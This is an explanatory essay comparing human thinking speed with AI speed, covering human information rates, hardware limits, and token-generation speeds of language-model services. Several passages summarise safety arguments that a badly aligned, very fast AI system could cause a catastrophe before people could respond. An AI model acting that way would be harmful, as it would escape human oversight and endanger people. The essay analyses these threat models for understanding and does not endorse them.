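# Human Thinking Speed and Machine Speed: Whether Machines Have an Advantage and What It Means for Safety

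## The question and the terms it needs

Debates about the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) often compare human thinking speed with machine speed. A computer's parts switch on and off billions of times a second, far more often than a nerve cell can fire, and a computer can multiply billions of numbers in about the time a person needs to read one of them. But the same computer may take hours to answer a hard research question, or fail to answer it. Some people conclude that machines are fast only at arithmetic and will not outpace humanity. Others expect that the speed of their parts will eventually make machines fast at everything they do.

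On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published papers on hundreds of open mathematics problems, produced by an unreleased model. The average result took as much computation as roughly three hours of thinking by its ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count 372 problems with a claimed result out of about 4,000 that OpenAI posed, so the model had no claimed result for roughly nine in ten. They add that only 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and that OpenAI had already withdrawn three. OpenAI has not said which problems the model failed to solve, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the model ran out of time on them or could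 not have solved them at any speed.

Which problems machines can solve in hours, and which they can't solve at all, also changes over time. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tests AI systems on 68 conjectures from problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied, all of them open in August 2026. Each system gets one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time. Of the five systems tested in the paper, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of the problems and the other four solved none. By 29 October, 17 of the 68 had been solved, many of them in OpenAI's October release. In December, djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026) called the leading systems superhuman at solving open mathematical problems, and reported that an employee of the AI company Anthropic, working with its internal models, had proved the Riemann hypothesis.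 These results are mostly evidence of gains in what machines can do, and weaker evidence of how fast they do it.

### The reassuring argument

Few writers set this argument out in full, but it has a clear shape:

1. Machines have proved faster than people only at fixed procedures, such as arithmetic.
2. Open-ended reasoning (work on problems with no known procedure, where the solver must also choose what to try) is a different kind of work.
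3. A machine able to do open-ended reasoning would do it no faster than a person.
4. So machines will not outpace people.

Speed and intelligence are easy to confuse. Mind Matters' *For Computers, Smart Is Not the Same Thing as Fast* (2021) gives the example of Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 and seemed smarter because it played much faster than a person could. But chess also makes it hard to draw a firm line between calculation and thought. AISafety.info's *Will AI be able to think faster than humans?* notes that chess and Go both once seemed to require human-like thought, until programmers reduced them to calculation. It also grants that people can still solve many problems that AI cannot solve at all.

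The argument depends mostly on the claim that a reasoning machine would be no faster than a person, which does not follow from the two premises before it. A lack of proof that machines reason quickly does not prove that they reason slowly. *The first AI probably won't be very smart* supports the claim by citing one of the largest computers of its day, which needed 40 minutes to simulate one second of brain activity, 2,400 times slower than real time. That figure is relevant to machines that think by simulating brain tissue, but it has little bearing on a machine that reaches the same answers with less computation.

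A better reason, from the discussion under Ege Erdil's *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, is that machines tend to get slower as they become more general. A computer multiplies at least ten billion times faster than a person, while the language models of a few years ago were about twenty times faster than a typist. The trend looks real, but it doesn't explain why the advantage should shrink to exactly zero when a machine reaches human ability. Even if it did shrink to zero, the conclusion would need more support, because a thousand machines working at human speed can finish any job that divides well faster than one person can.

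### The alarming argument

The opposing argument is that faster parts make thinking faster, so tasks finish sooner and research speeds up, which leads to events that happen too quickly for people to respond.

AISafety.info supports the start of the argument with a thought experiment. Suppose a program reproduces everything in a human brain that matters for thinking. The brain can perform hundreds of steps in a row each second and a digital computer can perform billions, so the program could do the same thinking in far less time, perhaps millennia of research in a day. If such a program is possible, the limits on AI are at least that high, even though advanced AI will probably not resemble a sped-up brain. A badly aligned system could then cause a catastrophe while people stood "almost frozen in time".

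Other writers make the same point from physics and biology. Idle Words' talk *Superintelligence* lists, among the premises behind such arguments, the claim that human cognitive speed is an accident of evolutionary history. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, holds that the laws of physics permit minds tens of thousands of times faster than human ones, if not millions or billions. These claims concern what is possible. Physics alone does not settle whether anyone will build such a machine, or at what cost.

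Each link of the chain can fail while the others hold:

- Faster parts may not give faster thoughts. Erdil points out that a chip's clock ticks thousands of times before the chip finishes even one of the matrix multiplications that make up a language model's work.
- Faster thoughts may not finish a task sooner if most of them are wrong, or if the problem is beyond the thinker.
- Finished tasks may not speed up research if the researchers are waiting for an experiment to run.
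- Faster research may change little until somebody builds what the papers describe, and people who have prepared for fast events do not have to think at the speed of those events.

*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, illustrates the last point with an example of shoplifting. If someone steals chewing gum from Target, the American retailer, an employee can try to stop the thief at once. The company as a whole thinks slowly, but it decided months or years earlier to put an employee there.

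A link may also hold weakly. Parts that run a million times faster could make thinking a hundred times faster and research only twice as fast. Doubling the speed of research would be important, but it wouldn't make people effectively motionless compared with machines. The failure of one argument also doesn't establish the other. Machines might reason much faster than people and still change the world at a pace people can manage.

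### Serial speed, latency, throughput and capability

Much of the disagreement comes from using "fast" for several different quantities. Serial speed is how quickly a system completes steps that each need the result of the one before. Latency is the time from the start of one step or request to its result. Throughput is the total work per second across everything running at once.

A courier firm shows the difference. Suppose a normal delivery takes 30 minutes, including the drive back. The firm can hire one courier who drives twice as fast, or ten who drive at normal speed. One customer wants five deliveries in a row, where the courier gets the next address at each stop.

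| | One delivery (latency) | Deliveries per hour (throughput) | Chain of five (serial speed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One courier, normal speed | 30 minutes | 2 | 150 minutes |
| One courier, double speed | 15 minutes | 4 | 75 minutes |
| Ten couriers, normal speed | 30 minutes | 20 | 150 minutes |

Ten couriers deliver five times as many parcels as the fast one, but having more couriers doesn't speed up the customer's chain of deliveries, because nobody can set out for the second address until someone has reached the first. In general, if each step has latency *t*, a chain of *n* dependent steps takes *n* × *t*, however many workers are available.

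General capability is the range and difficulty of tasks a system can do, however long it takes. For example, no van in a fleet can deliver a parcel to an island with no bridge, however much time it has. Speeds can be compared meaningfully only on tasks that both sides can complete, since, as one commenter under Erdil's post puts it, a system that cannot solve a problem is neither faster nor slower at it.

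Even then people disagree about what to measure. Erdil prefers throughput, the total arithmetic a system performs, and a commenter on his post gives a good reason to distrust latency alone. OpenAI's GPT-4 took longer to produce each word than the weaker GPT-3.5, yet it would be odd to call GPT-3.5 the faster thinker on a difficult job. The commenter prefers to compare how long each side takes on the hardest tasks both can do. That seems the better measure for questions about whether machines outpace people, because total arithmetic alone can't be used to tell when a task will be finished.

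The times reported for AI mathematics may also measure different things. OpenAI reports three hours per result, but this is an amount of computation, which several copies of the model running in parallel could complete in less than three hours. Hindustan Times reports 88 hours for the same model's claimed solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and this appears to be elapsed time.

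### Tokens and forward passes

The current debate centres on language models, which read and write text in tokens, units that are often a short word or part of a word. To produce each token, a model runs its neural network once from input to output, which is called a forward pass. The network consists of layers, and each layer works on the output of the one before. Erdil takes a typical model to have about a hundred layers with at least two large matrix multiplications in each, so a forward pass contains about two hundred serial steps.

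In standard generation, each pass produces one new token. The next pass cannot start until that token has been added to the text, because it depends on every token so far. The passes for a long answer must therefore run one after another, like the courier's chain of addresses. The operator can serve many users in the same pass, which raises throughput without making any one user's answer arrive sooner.

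Models that reason at length do so largely by writing tokens, most of which the user may never see. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that ChatGPT Pro writes between one and twenty million tokens in three hours. How fast such a system thinks depends on the time per token, the number of tokens it needs, and how much of the work it can divide among copies of itself.

### Three forms of superintelligence

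Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes three ways a mind could exceed human minds, one of which is speed. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human intellect can do, but much faster. His simplest example, which *From HLAI to Superintelligence* quotes, is an emulation of a whole brain on fast hardware. At ten thousand times human speed, the emulation could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. These figures multiply the time elapsed by the speedup (five hours at ten thousand times human speed is equivalent to a little under six years), and they assume that the thesis requires only thought.

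A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any present system across many general fields. It does best on problems that split into parts its members can work on in parallel. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* explains that corporations are the nearest existing thing, although Bostrom reserves the term for systems much more powerful than any current human group. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and thinks far better. Bostrom compares its advantage over people to people's advantage over other animals. In the courier firm comparison, a speed superintelligence is the fast driver, a collective superintelligence is the large fleet, and a quality superintelligence is the vehicle that can cross water.

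One fast mind is not equivalent to many ordinary ones. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of a person running at ten times normal speed, who can look up a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching separately find it only a little sooner than one would. The guide suggests that a fast mind can do at least as well as a comparable group at anything, since it can do the parts of a job in turn and wastes less effort on communication. Groups do bring more diverse knowledge and approaches, but the guide responds that a single fast system could try different approaches at different times. This is persuasive only if the system can change its approach, because running faster does not remove a mind's blind spots.

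Bostrom also thinks that each form could eventually create the others, so the differences between them would matter most early on. This links his three forms to the idea of a takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. A takeoff is called fast if this period is short, regardless of how quickly the AI thinks. Slow thinkers might produce a fast takeoff if there were huge numbers of them, and a takeoff driven by quick thinkers might still be slow if they had to wait for new factories.

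### Three senses of "safe"

Someone who says that people are safe from fast machines could mean that machines cannot outthink people. The reassuring argument defends this claim, which depends on more than speed. A quality superintelligence working at human pace would make the claim false, and a large enough collective might too.

The claim could instead be that machines cannot act before people respond. Here latency matters far more than intelligence. A simple program that could not solve a children's puzzle can still issue a harmful command within a millisecond, before anyone could notice. Proof that machines are poor at open-ended reasoning would therefore not make people safe in this sense, but an automatic cut-off installed beforehand might.

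Or the claim could be that the world moves too slowly for machine speed to matter. An engineer who works on AI chips defends a version of this in a comment under Erdil's post. He believes that people could build hardware to run AI models about a million times faster than a brain, at great expense, but that a robot would gain little from it because its limbs could not move that fast and its cameras could not gather light quickly enough to register a new image. He expects research and development to run into physical limits at much lower speedups. The claim is strongest for work with materials, machines and living things, and weaker for mathematics and software, where much of the work can be done on a computer without waiting for experiments.

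## How fast people think

The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, of the California Institute of Technology, estimate that people think at about 10 bits per second, a widely reported figure. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) reviews measurements from most of a century, including laboratory experiments, typing and memory contests, and concludes that people perceive, decide and act at about this rate in all of them.

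A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, so ten bits are enough to pick one possibility out of 1,024. Zheng and Meister illustrate the rate of human thought with the game Twenty Questions, in which one player thinks of a thing and another tries to identify it. If twenty good questions are usually enough, the first player chose from about a million things (2^20), which is 20 bits of information. The ch​oice takes a few seconds, so the rate is 10 bits per second or less.

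### From keystrokes to bits

The method starts from how uncertain an observer would be about what a person will do in the next second. If each possible action *a* has probability *p(a)*, that uncertainty is the entropy:

H(A) = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

The entropy keeps growing as the observer measures movements more finely, so Zheng and Meister consider only behaviour with a definite task. For a typist, striking a different key is a different action, while striking the same key in 92 milliseconds instead of 91 is noise. They subtract the noise, which is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the whole context *C* (the task and everything the person has done so far):

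I = H(A) − H(A|C)

When the typist makes no mistakes, the second term is zero.

An advanced typist copies 120 words a minute, or 2 words a second. A keyboard with 32 equally likely keys would give 5 bits per keystroke, but English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, an estimate that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, published in 1951. So the typist's rate is:

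2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s

Typists rely on this predictability, and they slow down sharply when they have to copy random letters.

In blindfolded Rubik's cube contests, competitors study the cube, then put on a blindfold and solve it from memory, so taking in information is separate from acting on it. In one record solve of 12.78 seconds, the study phase took about 5.5 seconds. The cube has about 2^65 arrangements, so the competitor took in about 65 bits at roughly 11.8 bits per second. Zheng and Meister apply the same calculation to memory contests. A shuffled deck of cards has about 2^226 possible orders, and the 2018 record holder memorised one in 12.74 seconds, a rate of about 17.7 bits per second.

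Their full table covers twelve activities:

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 |
| Pressing the key that matches a lamp | about 5 |
| Tetris, top-ranked players | about 7 |
| StarCraft, professional players | 10 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Laboratory movement tasks | 10–12 |
| Studying a Rubik's cube before a blindfolded solve | 11.8 |
| Listening to English | about 13 |
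| Memorising a deck of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |
| Speaking (17 languages) | 39 |

The entries differ by a factor of ten, so 10 bits per second is an order-of-magnitude estimate. Some entries are also rough. For Tetris, Zheng and Meister allow 36 placements per piece (about 5.2 bits) and three to four pieces a second, which gives 16 to 21 bits per second rather than the 7 listed. Errors of this size matter little to their main point, which is the contrast with the rate at which the senses take in information.

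Zheng and Meister estimate that one cone, a light-sensitive cell in the eye, can transmit about 270 bits per second. An eye has about 6 million cones, which together could transmit 1.6 billion bits per second. That is roughly a hundred million times the typist's 10 bits per second, and they suggest this ratio may be the largest unexplained number in brain science. However, the 1.6 billion is what the cones could carry under ideal conditions, which they rarely meet, while the 10 includes only what mattered to the task. The ratio gives an idea of how much the brain discards, but it doesn't mean that people could think a hundred million times faster.

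### Whether output measures thought

Speech looks like the clearest exception to the limit. In *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency*, Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019) found that languages carry about 39 bits per second despite large differences in their syllables. They multiplied the information in each syllable, between 5 and 8 bits, by the number of syllables per second, according to *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*, a summary from CNRS, the French national research agency. At that rate, a language with 5 bits per syllable would need about eight syllables a second, and one with 8 bits would need about five.

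Listeners can guess much of what is coming, though, and accounting for this more fully lowers the estimate. Bergey and DeDeo (2024), in *From "um" to "yeah"*, used a language model to estimate how predictable each word was in recorded English conversations, given more than half a minute of the preceding talk. For example, "protein" is a rare word, but it is unsurprising in a sentence about eating more fish. Across about 55,000 runs of twelve words, speech averaged 4 bits per word and 13 bits per second. Zheng and Meister reach the same rate for someone listening to a narrator at 160 words a minute. Some seconds of casual conversation carry much more, but speech no longer looks like a serious exception.

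A second objection is that people do a great deal without attending to it. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that Zheng and Meister had left out the signals the body uses to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that including them would give a vastly higher rate. He called the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks, so his objection limits the figure of 10 bits per second to those tasks. The whole nervous system handles far more, but the extra capacity is used for things like staying upright and can't be redirected to a mathematics problem.

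Zheng and Meister respond to a related suggestion, that the brain absorbs large amounts of visual detail without awareness. They cite an experiment in which growing up surrounded by vertical stripes changed the wiring of kittens' visual cortex. The kittens saw edges with orientations spanning about 40 degrees instead of the usual 180, and learning that fact perfectly requires only log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. This is a good answer for general statistics of that kind, but their reply about other kinds of unconscious learning, that nobody has made a convincing proposal, is weaker.

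The objection most relevant to thinking speed is that a small output can require a lot of work. Paradromics, a company that develops brain implants and so has an interest in the answer, describes a game in which the player shoots left on seeing a cat and right on seeing a dog. Each picture leads to one bit of output, but the player's visual system has to process the whole scene. Output rate reflects even less of the work when the task is harder. If a mathematician takes eight hours to decide whether a conjecture is true, her output is one bit in 28,800 seconds, which is a poor measure of how fast she thinks.

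Some experiments come closer to measuring the decision itself. In *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016) varied how uncertain the stimuli were and how long people saw them, then used the accuracy of the responses to estimate the capacity of cognitive control, which selects what the mind deals with next. They estimated it at 3 to 4 bits per second, which suggests that slow finger movements do not fully explain the low rates. But the tasks were brief decisions with known answers. Open-ended reasoning has no fixed list of possible actions, so 10 bits per second is better evidence of how fast people make simple choices than of how fast they solve hard problems.

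### Whether an implant would lift the limit

Elon Musk has said that the purpose of Neuralink, his brain-implant company, is to help people keep up with fast machines by connecting their brains to them instead of communicating through the fingers, which he considers too slow. Zheng and Meister predict that his brain would still communicate with the computer at about 10 bits per second, so a telephone would work as well. They argue that the fingers and voice are not the bottleneck, because people take in information about as slowly as they give it out. People who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded, for instance, spend about as long studying the cube beforehand as turning it, which would be a strange coincidence if their hands were limiting their speed.

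Existing devices don't test the prediction, because most are slower than the body and so don't show what happens when the connection is faster than the person. Zheng and Meister cite an implant that decodes intended handwriting at 90 characters a minute, or 1.5 bits per second, and another that decodes intended speech at up to 62 words a minute. In *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, people managed about 5 to 6 bits per second with a mouse and less than 0.5 with the brain-computer interface. Such devices can still be very valuable to someone who cannot move or speak.

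Paradromics' *Think Fast* claims over 200 bits per second for the company's own implant. This is the device's information transfer rate, and a person could express 200 bits per second through it only if they could decide what to express that quickly. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds*, distinguishes the signals a device can record, the brain states a computer can decode from them, and what the person means to express. More electrodes help with the first two. But a decoder may pick up a word the speaker is only considering or is trying not to say, so the speaker has to confirm it, which takes time.

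Jiang also points out a gap in the case against fast implants. All the existing measurements come from people using their natural bodies, so they can't rule out a faster stream of plans or meanings inside the brain. Experiments are needed to find out how large that stream might be. Zheng and Meister's prediction is still only a prediction, but it seems likely to be roughly right for deliberate communication, since perception is slow even when it involves little movement.

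### Reading, speaking, typing and reacting

Bits make it possible to compare very different activities, but words are easier to set beside the output of a language model. The ordinary rates are:

| Activity | Words per minute | Time per word |
|---|---|---|
| Typing (advanced typist) | 120 | 0.5 seconds |
| Speaking | 160–200 | 0.3–0.4 seconds |
| Reading | 230–540 | 0.1–0.3 seconds |

Zheng and Meister cite the lower speaking rate as the one recommended for instructional narration, and the higher rate follows from Bergey and DeDeo's figures for conversation. The reading range is wide because Zheng and Meister's numbers disagree. They calculate a rate of 28 to 45 characters a second, or about 340 to 540 words a minute, from how long the eye pauses and how many letters it takes in during each pause. They also say that speed readers can triple their rate to 700 words a minute, with some loss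 of comprehension, which implies an ordinary rate of about 230.

Reaction times are a measure of latency. In 1952 the psychologist William Hick had people respond to one of two to ten lamps by pressing the matching key. Their responses took hundreds of milliseconds, and the time grew with the logarithm of the number of lamps:

T = a + b log₂ n

Here *n* is the number of equally likely choices, *a* is a fixed delay and *b* is the extra time per bit. At about 5 bits per second, *b* is 0.2 seconds, so doubling the number of lamps adds about 0.2 seconds. *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* notes the implication that people gain information at a constant rate whether the choice is easy or hard. The psychologist Paul Fitts later found a similarly constant rate for reaching movements, where difficulty depends on distance and precision instead of the number of lamps.

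People's latency, the time they take to respond to a signal, differs from their throughput, the rate at which they can act. A typist takes several tenths of a second to respond to an unexpected signal, but she can strike a key every tenth of a second because she reads ahead and prepares several letters at once. If each letter appeared only after she had typed the one before, every keystroke would take her full reaction time. A long chain of reasoning is slow because each step must similarly wait for the result of the one before.

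### Room for a hundred steps

All these rates describe people from the outside. In 1982 the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard used a similar timing to work out something about the inside of the brain. A person can recognise a familiar object in about half a second. A neuron, which is about a million times slower than a computer component, needs a few milliseconds to respond to its inputs and pass a signal on. If each step takes 5 milliseconds, then:

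500 milliseconds ÷ 5 milliseconds per step = 100 steps

The brain cannot take much more than a hundred steps in sequence to recognise the object. A program that examined a picture one dot at a time would cover only a hundred dots in a hundred steps, so the brain must do a great many things at each step. *Artificial Stupidity* gives a shorter time, up to 100 milliseconds for a complex image, which would allow only about twenty steps and strengthen the argument.

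The anatomy of vision fits this conclusion. According to Zheng and Meister, each retina sends out a million signals, and about 10,000 modules in the primary visual cortex then work in parallel. A language model's forward pass is also highly parallel, with an enormous amount of arithmetic in each of its roughly two hundred serial steps.

The hundred-step limit applies to a single quick act such as recognising a face. A minute of thought allows about 12,000 such steps, and an afternoon allows millions. Deliberate thought is slow because people seem able to follow only one line of thought at a time. Zheng and Meister note that even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another, though a player who could examine them all at once would have a huge advantage. People asked to do two tasks at once have to delay the second. The brain therefore works mostly in series when it chooses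 a chess move, even though it uses massively parallel processing to recognise the board.

Nobody has a good explanation for why people think so slowly. A shortage of neurons seems unlikely, because a realistic model of a simple decision needs only about 2,000 of them, and the front part of the human brain has enough for 5,000 fruit fly brains. Zheng and Meister suggest that the reason is evolutionary, since the first brains steered animals towards food, and an animal can be in only one place and move in one direction at a time. Jiang adds that brains evolved to control muscles, and cites the neuroscientist György Buzsáki's suggestion that muscles set the brain's pace, which would explain why brain rhythms have stayed much the same across mammals even though brain volume has grown several thousandfold.

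If either explanation is right, people think slowly because of their bodies and ancestors, and a machine with neither would not have the same limit. But measurements of people cannot show how fast the machine would be. Zheng and Meister go further and expect machines to excel at every task people now do, because computing power doubles every two years. They mention that programs playing StarCraft against people have to be slowed to a human rate of actions, which is good evidence that machines can issue commands faster. But neither this nor the growth of computing power shows how long a machine would take to solve a hard problem.

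## From transistor speed to thinking speed

The usual case for expecting machines to think quickly starts from their parts. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that advanced AI could kill everyone, make this case in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*. Transistors, the tiny switches that make up a computer, can change state billions of times a second, while even the fastest neurons fire only about a hundred times a second. With one billion as the figure for the transistor, the ratio is:

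1,000,000,000 ÷ 100 = 10,000,000

One switch of a transistor does much less than one spike of a neuron, so Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that a machine needs 1,000 transistor steps in a row to do the work of a spike:

10,000,000 ÷ 1,000 = 10,000

At 10,000 times human speed, a machine would get through a day of human thought in about nine seconds.

The allowance of 1,000 covers only steps that must happen one after another. Representing a spike might take hundreds of transistors, but transistors that switch at the same time add no delay. Yudkowsky and Soares consider the allowance very generous. It would be enough for a spike whose strength changed at 999 points along its path, with each change depending on the one before. The allowance doesn't include the computation that decides whether the neuron fires. They write that nobody knows how many transistors that computation takes, but they would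 be surprised if it needed well over a thousand sequential steps.

The factor of 10,000 describes what is physically possible, not how fast present AI systems think. Yudkowsky and Soares add that the transistors of 2025 are already fast enough for such a machine once somebody knows which computations to run. Their claim depends heavily on that condition. A commenter on Ege Erdil's post recalls that Yudkowsky made the same comparison in a 2010 debate with the economist Robin Hanson and said the only barrier was that processors were running "spreadsheet algorithms" instead of the brain's. The factor applies to a machine that copies the brain's method. A machine with another method might need far fewer or far more steps for the same thought.

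### From clock ticks to tokens

Erdil's *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* criticises a cruder version of the argument, in which AI already thinks millions of times faster than people because the clock in a GPU (graphics processing unit, the kind of chip that runs most AI models) ticks about a billion times a second. He calculates how long a language model needs for one token:

1. A tick lasts about a nanosecond, which is too short for useful work. On the A100, a chip made by Nvidia, reading a number from the nearest memory takes about 30 ticks, and reading from the next nearest takes 200 to 350.
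2. With these and other delays, the quickest possible matrix multiplication takes about 4.5 microseconds. One that makes good use of the chip takes about 100 microseconds.
3. A typical model needs about 200 matrix multiplications in sequence for each token.
4. 200 × 100 microseconds = 20 milliseconds per token.
5. 1 second ÷ 20 milliseconds = 50 tokens per second.

The 100-microsecond figure reflects what operators can afford, because it assumes they keep the chip busy. At 4.5 microseconds per multiplication, the same calculation gives 0.9 milliseconds per token, or about 1,100 tokens per second. Running chips this way is physically possible, although it would waste most of their capacity and a large model would need a great many of them.

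A commenter points out that the neuron's side of the comparison has the same defect, because a single spike is not a useful piece of thinking either. It is fairer to compare one stage of the brain's processing with one matrix multiplication. The hundred-step estimate for recognising an object allowed 5 milliseconds per step, and Erdil allows 100 microseconds for each of the machine's steps, which makes them about 50 times shorter. This ratio is a rough guide because the two kinds of step do different work, but it describes language models much better than a ratio of ten million does.

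Erdil prefers to measure throughput, for which he uses FLOP/s, the number of additions and multiplications per second. He puts the brain at the equivalent of about 10^15 FLOP/s, roughly the same as Nvidia's H100, a later chip that draws 700 watts compared with the brain's 20. A leading model of the time needed between 10^11 and 10^12 operations to produce each token, so the same amount of computation as the brain does could produce 1,000 to 10,000 tokens per second. By this measure, no model was thinking faster than a person. Erdil would call AI faster in an important sense once all AI systems together did far more arithmetic than all eight billion people, whose total he puts at 8 × 10^24 operations per second.

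One reply is that a chip's FLOP/s measure results its user receives, while the brain's figure estimates internal activity that nobody can redirect to other work. For example, no one can write 1,000 tokens per second. Another method might also produce the same thoughts with much less arithmetic. Erdil answers that the abilities of neural networks depend closely on how much computation they use. That is a good reason to use FLOP/s to estimate how much thinking a stock of chips could do, but not to estimate how soon an answer will arrive.

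### How much faster hardware could go

Other replies to Erdil concern the room for improvement, and one of them compares the power density of brains and processors. The brain gives off about 10 watts from 1,000 cubic centimetres, or 0.01 watts per cubic centimetre. A desktop processor gives off about 100 watts per square centimetre. If the chip is a millimetre thick, that comes to 1,000 watts per cubic centimetre, 100,000 times the brain's figure. Chip designers usually use extra power to run the clock faster, so the commenter expects that anyone who could run the brain's computations in silicon could run them far faster than the brain does.

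But if one H100 matches one brain, as Erdil's figures imply, thinking 10,000 times faster would take the computing power of 10,000 H100s, which together draw 7 megawatts. The chips would also have to share the work without delaying one another.

The chip engineer who expects physical limits to slow research proposes giving every connection in a network its own multiplier, so that each layer finishes within a few clock ticks. Ordinary chips use the same multipliers for one part of a network after another. For a model with 175 billion connections, his design would take as much silicon as about 310,000 H100s. He estimates that it would run about a million times faster than a brain, whose neurons he takes to work at one or two thousand steps per second.

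Another commenter objects that signals cannot travel fast enough. For a network with 10^15 connections, such a chip would cover about two square kilometres, and the time light takes to cross a kilometre would limit the clock to about 300,000 ticks per second. The engineer would avoid this by dividing the network among thousands of smaller chips, although signals between them would still delay each token. Even 300,000 ticks per second is 300 times the rate he assumes for the brain, so the possible advantage would be smaller but would remain. He doubts that anyone will build the machine, because slower chips that share their hardware earn more for the same silicon and power.

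The mathematics also allows much greater speed. To multiply matrices, a machine with enough parts can calculate all the products at once and then add them in pairs, so the number of sequential steps grows only with the logarithm of the matrix's width. For a width of 12,288, as in OpenAI's GPT-3, the additions take about 14 rounds. A token that required 200 matrix multiplications in sequence would need about 3,000 rounds. If each round took ten ticks of a one-gigahertz clock, the token would take 30 microseconds, not counting the time signals take to travel.

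At least one company has built something similar on a small scale. Simon Willison, a programmer who follows model speeds on his blog, reported in February 2026 that the Canadian start-up Taalas was serving Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, at 17,000 tokens per second on a custom chip. Each token takes about 59 microseconds, less than Erdil allowed for a single multiplication. To reach this speed, Taalas rounded the model's numbers heavily, to three and six bits, which can make answers worse. It also had to design the chip around a model that was more than a year old when the product appeared.

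### The memory bottleneck

Most services run on general-purpose GPUs, where the main delay comes from moving data. A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, sit in memory outside the processor, and the processor has to read them again for every forward pass. Jacob Steinhardt (2023), in *What will GPT-2030 look like?*, gives a rough calculation for GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights. An A100 reads about 2,039 gigabytes per second, so at one byte per weight:

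2,039 ÷ 175 ≈ 12 forward passes per second

Faster multipliers would not help, because they would only spend longer waiting for weights.

An operator can serve many users each time the chips read the model's weights from memory, and can serve still more by buying chips and loading another copy of the model. Both methods raise throughput without speeding up any one answer.

To speed up one answer, the operator has to split each multiplication among several chips, so that each chip reads only part of the weights. In Steinhardt's example, GPT-3's main matrix measures 12,288 by 49,152. An A100 can work efficiently on blocks as small as 1,024 by 1,024, so the matrix divides into 12 × 48 = 576 blocks, one per chip. That is 72 times as many chips as in a standard eight-chip machine, but Steinhardt expects a speedup of only about 30 times.

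Cerebras (2026), which makes a competing kind of chip, attributes the rest to communication between chips, which have to exchange results at the end of every layer. Each additional chip slows the exchange and leaves less arithmetic for the others, so beyond a certain number, adding chips makes the model run slower.

Cerebras reduces the problem by using a whole silicon wafer as one chip, where other manufacturers cut the wafer into many. The wafer holds 44 gigabytes of memory beside its 900,000 processing cores, which can read 21 petabytes per second, about 7,000 times as much as an H100. A large model still needs several wafers. Each wafer stores complete layers, so it only has to pass the results of its last layer to the next wafer. The wafers work on each token one after another, so adding wafers makes room for a larger model but does not generate each token faster.

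### Services at hundreds of tokens per second

Cerebras's wafers now run one of OpenAI's leading models. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced in August that a small group of customers could use GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens per second, up to 14 times its standard speed. Cerebras says the model's architecture, weights, numerical precision and reasoning settings are the same as in the standard service. If so, the gain comes from hardware alone. Whole tasks speed up less than token generation does.

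Earlier services had usually gained speed by using a weaker model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026) presented a smaller version of a coding model that ran on Cerebras hardware at more than 1,000 tokens per second. When Willison asked it and the full model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle, the smaller model finished much sooner but drew a much worse pelican.

A fourteenth of 750 is about 54 tokens per second, very close to Erdil's 2024 estimate. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, gives a similar rate of 52.8 tokens per second for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Erdil's estimate still describes ordinary services well, but his claim that a forward pass could not be much quicker does not hold for specialised hardware. At 750 tokens per second, each token takes 1.3 milliseconds. If Sol needs 200 multiplications in sequence, each takes less than 7 microseconds,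 about a fifteenth of the time Erdil allowed.

More capable models can lose some of the gain in speed. On 30 September OpenAI introduced an Ultrafast service for GPT-6 Astra, its newer flagship. The service produces up to 300 tokens per second in the coding tool Codex, according to ITHome's *最高每秒 300 个词元* (2026). That is less than half of Sol's maximum.

These top speeds come from the companies that sell the services. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI* (Er, 2026), a Cerebras post, compares Sol's 750 with speeds that the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis reported for other models, and finds Sol 11 times faster than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. This probably overstates Sol's advantage, because it compares a supplier's maximum with a tester's measurements. Speeds also change after release. A comment under *What will GPT-2030 look like?* reports that one version of GPT-4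 fell from about 3,000 tokens per minute shortly after launch to about 1,200 later.

Willison's own readings confirm that models can reach speeds of this order, at least smaller ones. He recorded 1,833 tokens per second from Cerebras's public demonstration in 2024 and 857 from Google's experimental Gemini Diffusion in 2025. In June 2026 Google's DiffusionGemma returned 2,409 tokens to him in 4.4 seconds, or at least 500 per second.

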